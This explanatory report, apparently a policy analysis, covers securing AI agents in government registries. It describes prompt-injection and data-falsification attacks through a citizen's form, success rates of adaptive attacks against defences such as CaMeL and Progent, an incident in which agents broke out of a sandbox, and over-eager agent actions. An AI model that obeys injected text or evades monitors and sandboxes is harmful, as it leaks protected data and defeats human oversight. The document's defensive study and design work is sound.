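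FIDES stops the agent from copying protected data directly, but a recipient can still infer some of it from the agent's behaviour. For example, if the agent sends the father a different standard letter when the mother lives in the same municipality, he can infer roughly where she lives from the letter he receives, even though it contains no protected data. Preventing all such inference would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent has read a confidential record, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

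### A plan made before the form is opened

The father's instructions reach the agent while it is still deciding what to do. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes that decision before reading the form. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works. A planning model sees only the trusted instruction, here the official's, and writes a short program for the whole task. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from the form, a quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores the value with tags recording where it came from and who may receive it. The interpreter checks these tags before each tool call.

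For a change of address, the program might read the form, extract the new address, confirm custody in the register, update the record and send two letters. The father's request to email the case file would have no effect, because the program contains no such step and the planning model never receives his text. His false claim that the mother has agreed is more dangerous, because if the program uses the quarantined model to determine whether both parents consent, the claim can change the answer from no to yes. *CaMeLoT* notes that separating the planner from untrusted text may not stop an attacker from manipulating the data that a correctly chosen step uses, which is the problem the tags are meant to address.

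*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this weakness with attacks that falsify data instead of giving orders. Without a defence, 49.1 percent of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL's separate planner reduced this to 25.0 percent, and adding the tag checks reduced it only to 23.1 percent. The tag checks helped so little partly because the tested software dropped the "untrusted" tag when the quarantined model extracted a value. Developers can repair that fault, but it shows how much the defence depends on a monitor simple enough to examine.

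CaMeL also requires more preparation than a rule list. The planner writes its program before seeing any data, so it has to know the exact format of each tool's reply. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that agents needed full descriptions of these formats to be reasonably useful, and describes writing them as a modest, one-time job. Registries have an advantage because services such as X-Road's already return data in fixed templates. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than light defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

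A change of address follows much the same legal steps every time. An office could therefore have a programmer write and test a program for these steps once, and use a model only to read the forms. The office would lose the flexibility that makes agents attractive, but it would know in advance every query the software can send. Unusual cases would have to be handled another way, probably by an official.

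### Separate compartments

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applies an idea from web browsers and mobile phones, which keep applications apart so that one cannot read another's data. Each application runs in its own compartment with its own copy of the model. A trusted hub receives the user's request and passes it to the right compartment. Applications can exchange only well-defined requests, and only through the hub with the user's permission.

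In the father's case, one compartment could read the form, another could query the register and a third could write letters. The compartment that reads his instructions would then have no access to the register or to email. On a standard set of test requests, IsolateGPT could do everything that a system without compartments could. It took less than 30 percent longer for about three-quarters of the requests, and more than that for the rest.

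Compartments contain a malicious application well but are much weaker against false information. The falsified-data attacks still succeeded 40.7 percent of the time under IsolateGPT because they did not change the agent's overall plan. If the approved plan already sends information from the form to the letter-writing compartment, it sends the father's false statement too.

### When the attacker adapts

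AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, so a defence can score well by recognising their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used another model to rewrite each attack over six rounds, giving it only the success rates of earlier versions. The paper tested this method against ten defences and five models.

Filters that look for suspicious text fared worst. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but let through 28.0 percent of the rewritten ones. Against DataFilter, another filter, the success rate rose from 12.6 percent for fixed attacks to 33.4 percent for rewritten ones. Progent did better, letting through 7.7 percent of the rewritten attacks and reducing usefulness by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

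Newer models resist attacks better on their own. Only 0.3 percent of the fixed attacks worked against Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence. But a public office has to accept forms from everyone, including people who keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.3 percent chance of success, someone who submitted 500 forms would have about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A rule that blocks the call does so on every attempt.

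The precision of the official's instruction also mattered. Ma and colleagues compared precise requests, such as changing an address to one stated in the request, with open ones, such as doing everything on a to-do list. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases with open requests, compared with 43 to 64 percent with other requests. Three filters that did well against the fixed texts let through 46 to 54 percent of the rewritten attacks on open requests.

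Progent stayed at or below 11 percent for every type of request, often because it allowed only read-only tools when the request named no action. That is safe, but an agent told only to "deal with this form" could not update the address. The office should give the agent a defined procedure and the case number.

Nobody has tested these systems on the father's form, so the table shows the outcomes their designs imply if the office has set them up correctly.

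| Design | Email the case file to an outside address | Put the mother's address in the father's letter | Accept the false claim that she agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent: rules for each call | Blocks | Allows, unless the rules fix the letter's text | Allows |
| MiniScope: smallest set of scopes | Depends on the official refusing the permission | Allows | Allows |
| FIDES: labels on data | Blocks | Blocks, if the address has the right label | Blocks, if the office does not trust answers taken from the form |
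| CaMeL: plan made in advance | Blocks | Blocks, if the tags limit who may receive the address | Allows, unless the tags require another source |
| IsolateGPT: compartments | Depends on the official refusing the connection | Allows, if the letter writer receives the address | Allows |

### The sandbox and the credential broker

A monitor on tool calls cannot stop actions an agent takes without them. Many agents can write and run code, which could open a network connection or search the computer for passwords. A sandbox limits what the code can reach. A common form is a short-lived virtual machine, a simulated computer that the office starts from a clean copy for one case and deletes afterwards. This removes the files from the father's case, and anything his text caused the agent to leave behind, before the agent starts the next one.

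The virtual machine should reach only network destinations on an approved list. A gateway outside the machine has to enforce this list, because an agent that controls the machine could change settings inside it. The list can be much shorter than one for open web research, as in the Medicare case, because the municipal agent needs only the case system, the register's gateway and the letter service. It should exclude any service that passes requests on to the wider internet, such as a general email server.

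Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An office should try to break out of its own sandbox before it lets an agent handle real cases, and should keep anything valuable out of the sandbox.

Passwords and tokens are usually the most valuable things an agent holds. In MiniScope, a program between the agent and the services keeps them instead. This kind of program is often called a credential broker. When the agent asks to read the child's record, for example, the broker checks the request against the permissions. If they allow it, the broker makes the call with the real login and returns only the answer. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however cleverly it reasons. An attacker who copied all of the agent's memory would find the case data but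 no login to use elsewhere.

The broker does not stop a deceived agent's request if the request is within the rules. Like the case software that makes narrow tokens, it also holds broad access that an attacker could take over. The office can reduce that danger by giving the broker rights only while a case needs them. Microsoft recommends the same approach for agents, with a stable identity, extra rights granted for one workflow at a time, and an automatic return to the minimum afterwards. If the register also checks each request itself, someone who controls the broker still cannot exceed the rights currently in force.

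### Misuse within valid rights

None of these designs solves the problem of the false claim about the mother's consent, because the agent is allowed to update the child's address and the father is allowed to report a move. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the rights a task needs. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) similarly notes that a system may permit a call based on legitimate evidence that is out of date or no longer has a known source. It proposes keeping the ordinary permission check and adding a veto over the whole task and a stored record of each step.

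Software can do more here if the office specifies who has to supply each fact. The update could require a consent record that only the mother can create, for instance by signing in to the portal herself. The father's sentence would then have no effect, however the model interpreted it. The office can also require trusted records for custody, which the register already holds, and for identity. It cannot do this for facts that no trusted source records, such as where the child sleeps. Someone has to judge those, and a deceived agent with permission to record the answer can record the wrong one.

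Data can also leave through a channel that the agent needs. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a user who permanently allows an agent to search files for one project and to send email with attachments. The agent later searches the user's home directory and emails sensitive files from it. The system allows this because it checks only which tool the agent is using, and the user has approved both. The paper proposes ConLeash, which has the user approve a source and a recipient together, for example brochures from the sales folder to one customer. A registry office could likewise allow the agent to send data from the father's and child's records to the father, but nothing from the mother's.

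Fixed letters would further limit how much the agent can disclose. If the agent can only choose among four approved texts, each letter reveals at most two bits of information, because two yes-or-no answers can identify one of four options. The father could still submit repeated forms and learn a little from each reply. The office would have to limit how many replies he can get about the same child, or ensure the choice of letter never depends on the mother's record.

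## Which registry actions should need a human decision?

A municipal office needs an official to judge facts that no trusted record settles, such as where a child actually sleeps. If officials also had to approve every lookup, they would spend their day on approvals and would probably stop reading what they approved. The office therefore has to choose which actions require a human decision.

### Ranking actions by harm and reversibility

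Whether an action needs a human decision depends mainly on how badly a mistake could hurt someone and whether the office can undo it. The usual division between reading and writing doesn't match these criteria, because reading a sensitive record can deserve more protection than drafting a change. If a father learns a mother's secret address, no correction can take it back, whereas an official can delete a mistaken draft before any other office sees it.

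| Action | Worst likely harm | Can the office undo it? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a fact, such as whether parent and child share an address | One fact reaches the wrong person | No, but little leaks | Agent, with fixed questions and a quota |
| Read a record | Someone learns a secret address or a diagnosis | No | Agent for people in an open case; official for protected records |
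| Draft a change | The draft misleads the official who reviews it | Yes | Agent |
| Submit a change | The person loses a benefit or misses a court letter | Usually, though the effects may last | Official or citizen, apart from narrow routine cases |
| Change legal status, such as recording a death or the end of a residence right | The person loses income, a bank account or the right to stay | The entry, yes; the consequences, often not | Two officials, with notice to the person |

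Circumstances can move an action down the table, towards stricter control. Confirming that a woman lives at a certain address is usually harmless, but not if the address is a shelter. The direction of a change matters too. If an agent wrongly grants a benefit, the state loses money and may recover it, although a demand for repayment can hurt a poor family. If it wrongly stops a benefit, a family may miss a rent payment before anyone corrects the entry.

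### Living people in the US death records

In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration recorded thousands of living immigrants as dead. No AI agent is known to have taken part, but the consequences would have been the same if one had. According to a protest letter published by the Office of Senator Hirono (2025), the agency compiles death reports and shares them with federal agencies, banks and credit bureaus, which use them to avoid paying people who have died. CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants* describes the entry as "a financial death", because banks that rely on the data may cut the person off.

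Emails that the Social Security Administration (2025) released under freedom of information law show how the decision was made. On the evening of 7 April, a senior official forwarded guidance from the Department of Homeland Security to Leland Dudek, the acting commissioner. Dudek accepted it as a valid law enforcement request 36 minutes later. He wrote that the agency had no appropriate way to withdraw a Social Security number, so he ordered staff to rename the Death Master File the "Ineligible Master File" and add the people whom law enforcement identified. He wrote that their "financial lives" would be terminated.

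Homeland Security emailed the full list at 9:05 the next morning, according to an earlier release by the Social Security Administration (2025). It described the people listed as immigrants with temporary permission to stay who were on the terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records. Dudek had apparently approved the entries before his agency received the names, so the human decision was about a category of people, and he could not have checked any individual case.

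The list put 6,231 people into the death records, according to a letter from the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025). About eight weeks later, in early June, the agency updated its records so that they no longer appeared as dead. But from 23 June it attached a special indicator to their records, marking each number as belonging to someone without current immigration status. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump administration pushes Social Security Administration to misclassify immigrants as dead* cites a New York Times report that they now appeared as "unverified" in the system banks use to check numbers. A bank would therefore still have a reason to turn them away.

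The inspector general's office decided not to examine the matter further, though it had begun a separate review of deaths that the agency recorded wrongly between 2020 and 2024.

The register's software could have refused any death entry without evidence of that person's death. An accuracy check would not have helped, since the agency knew the people were alive. Dudek might have ordered staff to change the software, but that would have taken longer than 36 minutes and involved more people who could object. An agent with permission to record deaths needs the same evidence requirement, because a deceived agent could submit 6,231 entries in minutes.

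### Separating the draft from the change

Drafting a change and committing it should require separate permissions. RIA in Estonia makes a similar distinction between retrieving information and performing an action. The agent's token lets it write only to a holding area, where a proposed change has no legal effect and other offices cannot see it. The official's separate login carries the permission to commit the change. When the official commits it, the register checks that the drafter and the approver are different parties, that the case is still open, and that nobody has altered the record since the agent drafted the change. Without that last check, an official could approve a correction to an entry that a court had changed an hour earlier.

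The father's false claim that the mother agreed would then produce only a draft. The official would still have to notice that her consent record is missing, unless the register blocks such a draft from being committed. It should do so wherever the law requires consent without exception.

An agency can require a second official to approve status changes. This protects best against one dishonest or pressured official, so the second should not report to the first. It might not have stopped the US entries, because the head of the agency ordered them.

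An office can require an official's approval once an agent's changes pass a set limit. It might let the agent commit up to 50 routine corrections a day, or benefit changes below 100 euros, without approval. The register has to add up the changes, since a deceived agent could otherwise split a payment of 5,000 euros into 51 payments of about 98 euros. It should also count how many people each approval covers. At five minutes each, 6,231 records would take about 519 hours to review, so nobody can meaningfully approve such a batch with one signature. Repeated refusals can also trigger human review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, returns to manual approval after its automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

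A register can also delay a change and notify the person it concerns. It could wait seven days before applying a new address and write to the old one, since a fraudster would receive anything sent to the new one. In the custody case, the mother would hear of the proposed move before the change took effect. The notice must not give either parent the other's protected address. Delay works badly when speed matters, such as when a pension office needs to stop payments after a real death. A death report could take effect at once if it comes with a doctor's certificate, and wait otherwise. Some people never open their post, so silence is weak evidence of agreement, and serious changes should still need an official's decision.

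The last mechanism is a digital signature that the agent cannot give. Estonians sign documents with an ID card and a PIN. If a citizen's agent prepares an address change, the signing software can compute a short code from the exact text, including the old address, the new address and the date. The citizen then signs that code. If the agent alters one character afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the register rejects the change.

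The protection fails if the agent knows the PIN or controls the screen, because it could then display one document and submit another. The citizen should therefore read the final text in the state's signing application, on a device the agent cannot operate.

### How carefully people approve

All of these mechanisms except automatic refusal depend on someone paying attention. The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, which used to ask programmers for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent. A high approval rate could mean that most commands were safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment.

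In one coding study, 1,053 paid testers worked without being told which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session to about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which a model judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

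Fatigue explains only part of the result, because the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even while they were fresh. Fewer prompts would help, but they would not stop approvers from being careless. Adding a human after the automatic check would not help much either, because the testers caught only six commands that the check had missed. The two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. Two-person approval is valuable only if each person already reads closely. Assuming they worked independently, two people who each caught 13.6 percent would together catch about 25 percent, while two officials who each caught 90 percent would catch 99 percent.

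Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its tool needs fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own work at stake, whereas caseworkers are accountable for what they sign. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In an earlier test, its automatic check let through 17 percent of 52 overeager actions. In the *Ajar* experiments, it left 30 percent of the unneeded access open.

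Caseworkers face a related danger, automation bias, which means accepting a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. In a German case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, lenders almost always refused a loan when the applicant had a poor score, according to the referring court's description in Verfassungsblog (2023). The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the scores were good or the staff had stopped judging for themselves. An office can find out by copying Anthropic's method, which is to plant wrong drafts among the real ones, never commit them, and count how many its officials reject.

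Programmers were far more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude presented. Some rejections must have been about taste rather than safety, but the rate suggests that people engage more with one substantial choice than with many small ones. A caseworker should likewise approve the outcome of a case once, and fixed limits should govern the individual lookups.

The approval screen should put the current entry beside the proposed one and name the source of each fact, so that the father's statement about consent is attributed to him. It should also show the official which offices will receive the change, which payments will stop, and the deadline for reversing it. The screen should list everyone the draft affects.

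The register's own software should build the approval screen from the register's data. Anthropic's automatic check is not given the agent's explanations, because they could lead it to a bad decision. The check also performed worse when it was given both the explanations and the tools' replies. People may be just as easy to persuade. An office could hide the agent's recommendation until the official has recorded a view, at least in contested cases.

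In most of the errors that Anthropic examined, its check detected the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), as permission for a drastic step. An official who sees only "consent: yes" could make the same mistake when the mother might have written only that the child could stay with the father over the summer, so the screen should show her exact words.

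### What the official positions require

In May 2026, a month before the Medicare intrusion, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, they advise never granting agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

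Taken literally, the second sentence would keep agents out of health registries altogether and out of much of a population register. The rest of the guidance is less absolute. It advises approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. Operators should require human approval where errors would have serious consequences, for instance before an agent deletes critical records, and the agent must not decide for itself when approval is necessary. The conclusion advises "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks" and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. The agencies seem to mean the strict sentence as a rule for now, though it is advice and does not bind any registry.

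The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is binding European law, and its Article 22 covers decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. On 7 December 2023, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (the SCHUFA judgment) that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

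The same reasoning could apply to an agent that recommends refusing a benefit if officials almost always follow its recommendations. The judgment concerned a score passed from one company to another, so a court would still have to decide how it applies inside a single office. But a registry can't safely assume that one click by an official makes the decision human. National law may authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards, and the conditions are stricter for health data. An agency that wants its agent to decide alone therefore needs a specific legal basis.

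In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop the change. White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and that talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own. The SCHUFA reading of Article 22 still applies until a new law passes.

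The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. For some remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing. Annex III classes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits as high-risk, but an agent that only updates addresses may fall outside the list.

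The oversight duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed it, and FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists human oversight among the obligations that moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the new date for Annex III systems. By that October, only one of the supporting technical standards had appeared, on quality management. Agencies buying AI agents now will have to work out for themselves what adequate oversight requires.

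### People who are waiting

Caution can hurt people who need a decision. A family waiting two months for child benefit may be worse off than one whose claim an agent occasionally gets wrong and an official corrects. Some evidence from Anthropic's customers also suggests that approvals slow work down. Programmers in companies who used the automatic check completed about 25 percent more code changes than those who did not, though the more productive teams may have adopted it first.

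How much a registry would lose by requiring a human decision depends on how its officials spend their time. Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims a month and each takes 20 minutes, 15 of them spent collecting records and filling in forms, for a total of 333 hours. If an agent did the collecting and drafting, and an official spent five minutes reviewing and deciding on each draft, the total would fall to 83 hours. The office would save 250 hours a month without letting the agent commit anything to the registry.

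The office could go further and require human approval only for the 200 claims that are contested, unusual or likely to be refused. Officials could then spend the full 20 minutes on each, 67 hours in all, and would be less likely to approve by habit. The other 800 would be favourable decisions that follow from trusted records, such as a birth entry and a matching address. Ordinary software can check those conditions exactly, and a person could review a random sample. The office would need a law that allows this and would still need the thresholds, because fraudsters would soon learn which claims avoid an official.

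Approval at the end addresses the agencies' concern about risk better than their concern about sensitive data, because the agent has already read the records by then. Even drafting a claim can mean reading family and income records. A government that wants the 250 hours saved by drafting has to depart from the agencies' literal advice, and should do so only where the limits on records, fields and recipients already work. For some queues, a safer option is to follow the agencies' suggestion to reduce or eliminate low-value processes. For example, an office could stop asking citizens for a certificate whose contents it can already look up.

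The reply is weakest for the people who wait longest. Their cases are often complicated by disputed custody, missing papers or a guardian whose powers only a court order defines, and officials would still handle them under any of these designs. These people gain only if staff spend the time the agent saves on their cases. If the office cuts staff instead, difficult claims will wait as long as before, while simple ones go through in a day.

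## What must be recorded so that misuse can be found and proved?

Suppose a mother discovers that her former husband knows her secret address. The municipal office that handled their child's change of address used an AI agent, and officials approved some of its actions. To find out how he got the address, an investigator needs an audit trail, a record of who did what, for whom, when and under which authority. An ordinary access log records an account name, a time and a record number. That was enough to identify the Dutch call-centre workers, because each account belonged to one person. But an investigator cannot tell from an agent's account name who set the task, which version of the software carried it out, or whether anyone approved it.

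### One entry, field by field

The model should supply as little of each log entry as possible, since a deceived agent would supply false details. Other parts of the system already have most of the information.

| Field | Where the register gets it | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | The case record, or the citizen's own mandate | For whom the agent acted, and whose record it opened |
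| Agent and version | The login service and the office's list of installed software | Which other cases the same faulty version handled |
| Responsible person | The case software | Who has to answer for the lookup |
| Mandate | The token | Whether the permission was valid and covered the request |
| Stated purpose | The case software, when the office opens the case | Whether the purpose fits the case |
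| Query | The request as it arrived | Exactly what the agent asked for |
| Fields returned | The register's own reply | What could have leaked |
| Policy decision | The reference monitor | Which rule allowed or refused the request |
| Approval | The approving official's own login | Who approved what, and when |

Organisations can easily lose track of who is responsible for an agent as the number of agents grows and staff change jobs. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, cites a practitioners' group that wants organisations to record an owner for every identity they issue. In Estonia, the pilot in RIA's agent project will test what evidence an agent's actions leave behind.

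In the mother's case, the office's agent had to write to both parents, so it needed her protected address. The register's entry for that lookup might look like this:

```
entry:          48213
time:           2026-12-03 10:42:07
acting for:     father 5678, applicant
record of:      mother 9012
agent:          municipal agent 31, run 8f2c
version:        software 4.2, model and instructions a91e
responsible:    official 417, family desk
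mandate:        case 5521, valid until 11:00
purpose:        notify other parent of proposed move
query:          read current address of person 9012
returned:       current address (value not stored)
policy check:   allowed, rule 7 of rule set 19
approval:       official 502, 10:41:50, used 1 of 1
```

The log entry records that the register returned the address, but not the address itself. A refused request would get the same kind of entry, with nothing under "returned", because a run of refusals is often the earliest sign of trouble. The entries are numbered consecutively, so a missing one is noticeable.

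This entry proves that the agent had a valid reason to read the address, but not that it put the address in the father's letter. To prove that, the investigator has to match the case and run numbers with the office's own records.

### How a chain of hashes exposes an altered entry

Someone with enough access to misuse a register may also be able to edit its log. A hash function, which computes a short code from any text, makes such edits detectable. The register computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

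h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy version is easier to check by hand. The toy function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of the person looked up, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Person looked up | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1234 | 7 × 0 + 1234 = 1234 | 234 |
| 2 | 9012 | 7 × 234 + 9012 = 10650 | 650 |
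| 3 | 5678 | 7 × 650 + 5678 = 10228 | 228 |

Suppose an administrator looked up the mother, person 9012, for the father, and now changes entry 2 to show person 1234 instead. An auditor who recalculates the hash for that entry gets 872, but the log still has 650. If the administrator also replaces 650 with 872, the auditor gets 782 for entry 3, where the log has 228. The administrator can replace that hash too. The hashes in the log are then 234, 872 and 782, and every calculation is correct.

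Only someone who kept a copy of the original 228 can prove the change. The register therefore has to send its latest hash regularly to a party that its own administrators cannot influence, such as the data protection authority. That party learns nothing about anyone's records from the hash. It should also store the number of entries, because deleting the last few leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent. If the register sends the hash and the count every minute, an insider has at most a minute to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

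The toy function is far too weak for real use because changes can leave the hash the same. Changing 9012 to 8012, for instance, would leave it at 650. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. But even a perfect chain protects only the entries the register recorded. It cannot show that those entries were true or that the register recorded every lookup.

### What registries and hospitals already log

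In X-Road, the requesting agency's gateway signs each request, the registry's gateway signs each reply, and both keep a copy. The gateways also send hashes of the messages to an independent timestamping service, which returns a signed statement of when it received them. If an agency altered its own log, the log would no longer match the signed copy at the other end.

The signature identifies only the organisation. X-Road's message format has a field for the user and an optional one for the case or document that prompted the query, but the asking agency fills in both. Estonia also publishes logs of the traffic, and *X-Road Insights*, a page the software company Nortal built from them, shows which organisations queried which registers between December 2025 and May 2026. These figures could reveal an agency whose queries suddenly doubled, but not whose records it opened.

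Hospitals have a common format for log entries called AuditEvent, which is part of HL7's FHIR standard. It has fields for the action, time, outcome, purpose, participants, records and query. FHIR uses the word "agent" for every participant, including doctors and servers, so an entry has to state which of them is an AI agent. The format has no dedicated field for an official's approval or for the version of a model's instructions, so a hospital would have to add those fields. The system that stores the entries has to protect them against tampering, because the format does not.

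In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires organisations to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health data, but it does not prescribe which details to record. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group that had not regularly reviewed its logs, agreed to pay $5.5 million in a settlement with the US Department of Health and Human Services. Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office daily for a year, reaching the records of 80,000 people.

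American patients have little chance of noticing such misuse. They can ask for a list of certain disclosures to outside parties, but the list leaves out those made for treatment, payment and the hospital's own operations. The department proposed a right to a full access report in 2011 but never adopted it.

Article 9 of the EU's European Health Data Space regulation will give patients the right to find out who opened their electronic health data, when, and which data. This information must be free and cover at least three years, and it can include automatic notifications. The right applies from 26 March 2029 to patient summaries and prescriptions, and from 26 March 2031 to medical images, test results and discharge reports. It covers access through the service that health professionals use, including emergency access. If a hospital gives an agent a separate route to the same data, patients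 may not see those lookups.

### What Estonians can see

Since 2017, Estonia's data tracker has let people see who viewed their data. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, each participating register builds its own X-Road service to a common specification. When someone opens the tracker, it queries these services and puts the results in one list, without keeping a central copy of the logs.

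Tähismaa (2026), in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*, reports that only 22 of more than 300 state databases had joined the data tracker by late November, because joining was voluntary. On 26 November the government approved a bill that would make it compulsory, with a final deadline at the end of 2030. Parliament has not yet voted on it. People would be able to see entries for three years. Sepp, Aas and colleagues (2026), in *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, the July memorandum explaining the bill, chose this period to match the time limit for claiming damages from the state. A register whose own law sets a shorter period may use that instead.

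The bill also changes who reports a lookup. In the July version, the body in charge of the register had to make the entries available. In the version Tähismaa describes, the agency that made the query has to send the entry, since it knows best which public task the query served. That should make the stated purposes more accurate, but it also means the agency reports on itself. Somebody should compare its entries with the register's own log, because a dishonest agency could leave some out.

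Estonia has already cut off agencies that did not let people see queries about their data. Investigators had access to a register of highly sensitive bank data on condition that account holders could see the queries from 1 October 2026. The tax authority and bailiffs met the deadline, but the police and the Internal Security Service did not. The justice ministry then asked for their access to be closed, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). The same condition would suit AI agents, because a government body that wants to use one has a strong reason to finish the logging first.

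Nobody appears to publish how often people open the tracker. The Estonian Information System Authority's *State Portal eesti.ee* reports that 700,000 people, about half the population, made 7.4 million visits in 2025 to the portal that hosts the tracker. The services private individuals used most were prescriptions, sick-leave certificates and the European health insurance card, so most visitors probably come for something other than the tracker.

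There is also little evidence of what the data tracker has uncovered. Justice minister Liisa Pakosta said it had helped identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). The report gives no details, so it is unclear whether citizens found these or auditors did, using the version of the tool that RIA offers them. In *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, Plantera interviews Maarja Kirss of the Data Protection Inspectorate, who describes a doctor opening a neighbour's file as a typical case. The fine is usually no more than 100 euros. Kirss believes that officials behave better because they know people can check. That is plausible, but with an AI agent, this knowledge can deter only the people who configure and supervise it.

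Agents could also make the tracker harder to read. Statistics Estonia asked not to join, partly because its bulk processing could add thousands of entries that mean nothing to the person concerned (Statistikaamet's *Arvamus avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsuse osas* (2025)). An agent that checks the same address at every step of a claim would have a similar effect. The tracker could show one line per case, such as "child benefit claim, 14 lookups by the office's agent", and let the reader expand it to see each lookup.

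### What the agent did between two queries

The register's log shows that agent 31 read the mother's address at 10:42. If the letter to the father went out at 10:50 with her address in it, the explanation is in the office's own software. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that ordinary logs of prompts and tool calls miss such failures because many happen while information moves from one place to another.

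An agent system holds information in four places: the text the model is currently working with, the full transcript of the run, a memory that lasts across runs, and the outside systems the agent acts on. The program around the model moves information between these places in eight ways, and it should record each move.

| Transfer | Example in the municipal office | What the program records |
|---|---|---|
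| Observation | The agent reads the father's form | Source, trust label and hash of the text |
| Context assembly | The program loads rules and earlier notes | Hashes of the rules and notes |
| Compaction | It shortens a long history to a summary | Which instructions and identifiers the summary kept or dropped |
| Memory write | The agent saves a note for later cases | Where the note came from and who wrote it |
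| Consolidation | The program merges old notes | The original notes, and which ones it replaced |
| Action | The agent queries the register or sends a letter | Tool, details, approval, and how often the agent has used that approval |
| Rollback | The office undoes a failed run | Which saved state it restored, and which effects remain |
| Delegation | The agent asks another agent to check an address | The task, the rights passed on and the answer |

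Suppose the official had told the agent never to give the father the mother's address, but the program left that instruction out when it summarised a long exchange. The compaction record would show the omission, whereas a log of tool calls would show only that the agent sent the letter. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, automatic summaries kept on average only 17 percent of users' constraints. In another, merging notes removed the limits attached to their source in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. The father's claim about the mother's consent could therefore end up recorded as an established fact.

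Each record contains the hash of the previous one, and the program stores the records where the agent cannot change them. Without a count of how often it has used an approval, an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can carry out one approved action several times.

Shah and Kathrotia built a working version and tested it on 240 runs. Half were normal, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of planted fault, including hidden instructions, lost constraints and reused approvals.

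| Type of log | Faults detected, out of 120 | Normal runs wrongly flagged, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 |
| Standard tracing of the agent's steps | 28 | 42 |
| Transfer records, exact checks only | 110 | 0 |
| Transfer records, all checks | 118 | 0 |

The transfer records also identified the step where the fault began in 118 of the 120 faulty runs, compared with 20 for the log of tool calls. Without the links between each piece of text and its source, the transfer records identified that step in 58 runs. The median time to write a record ranged from 12 to 82 microseconds, depending on the transfer, and the average record was 524 bytes.

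The researchers planted the kinds of fault they had designed their records to catch, so a high score was likely. The comparison is still useful because the tool-call log failed for lack of the necessary information. There were no false alarms in 120 normal runs, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.5 percent, or 250 in 10,000 runs. Shah and Kathrotia accept that the method still needs testing with live models in real systems.

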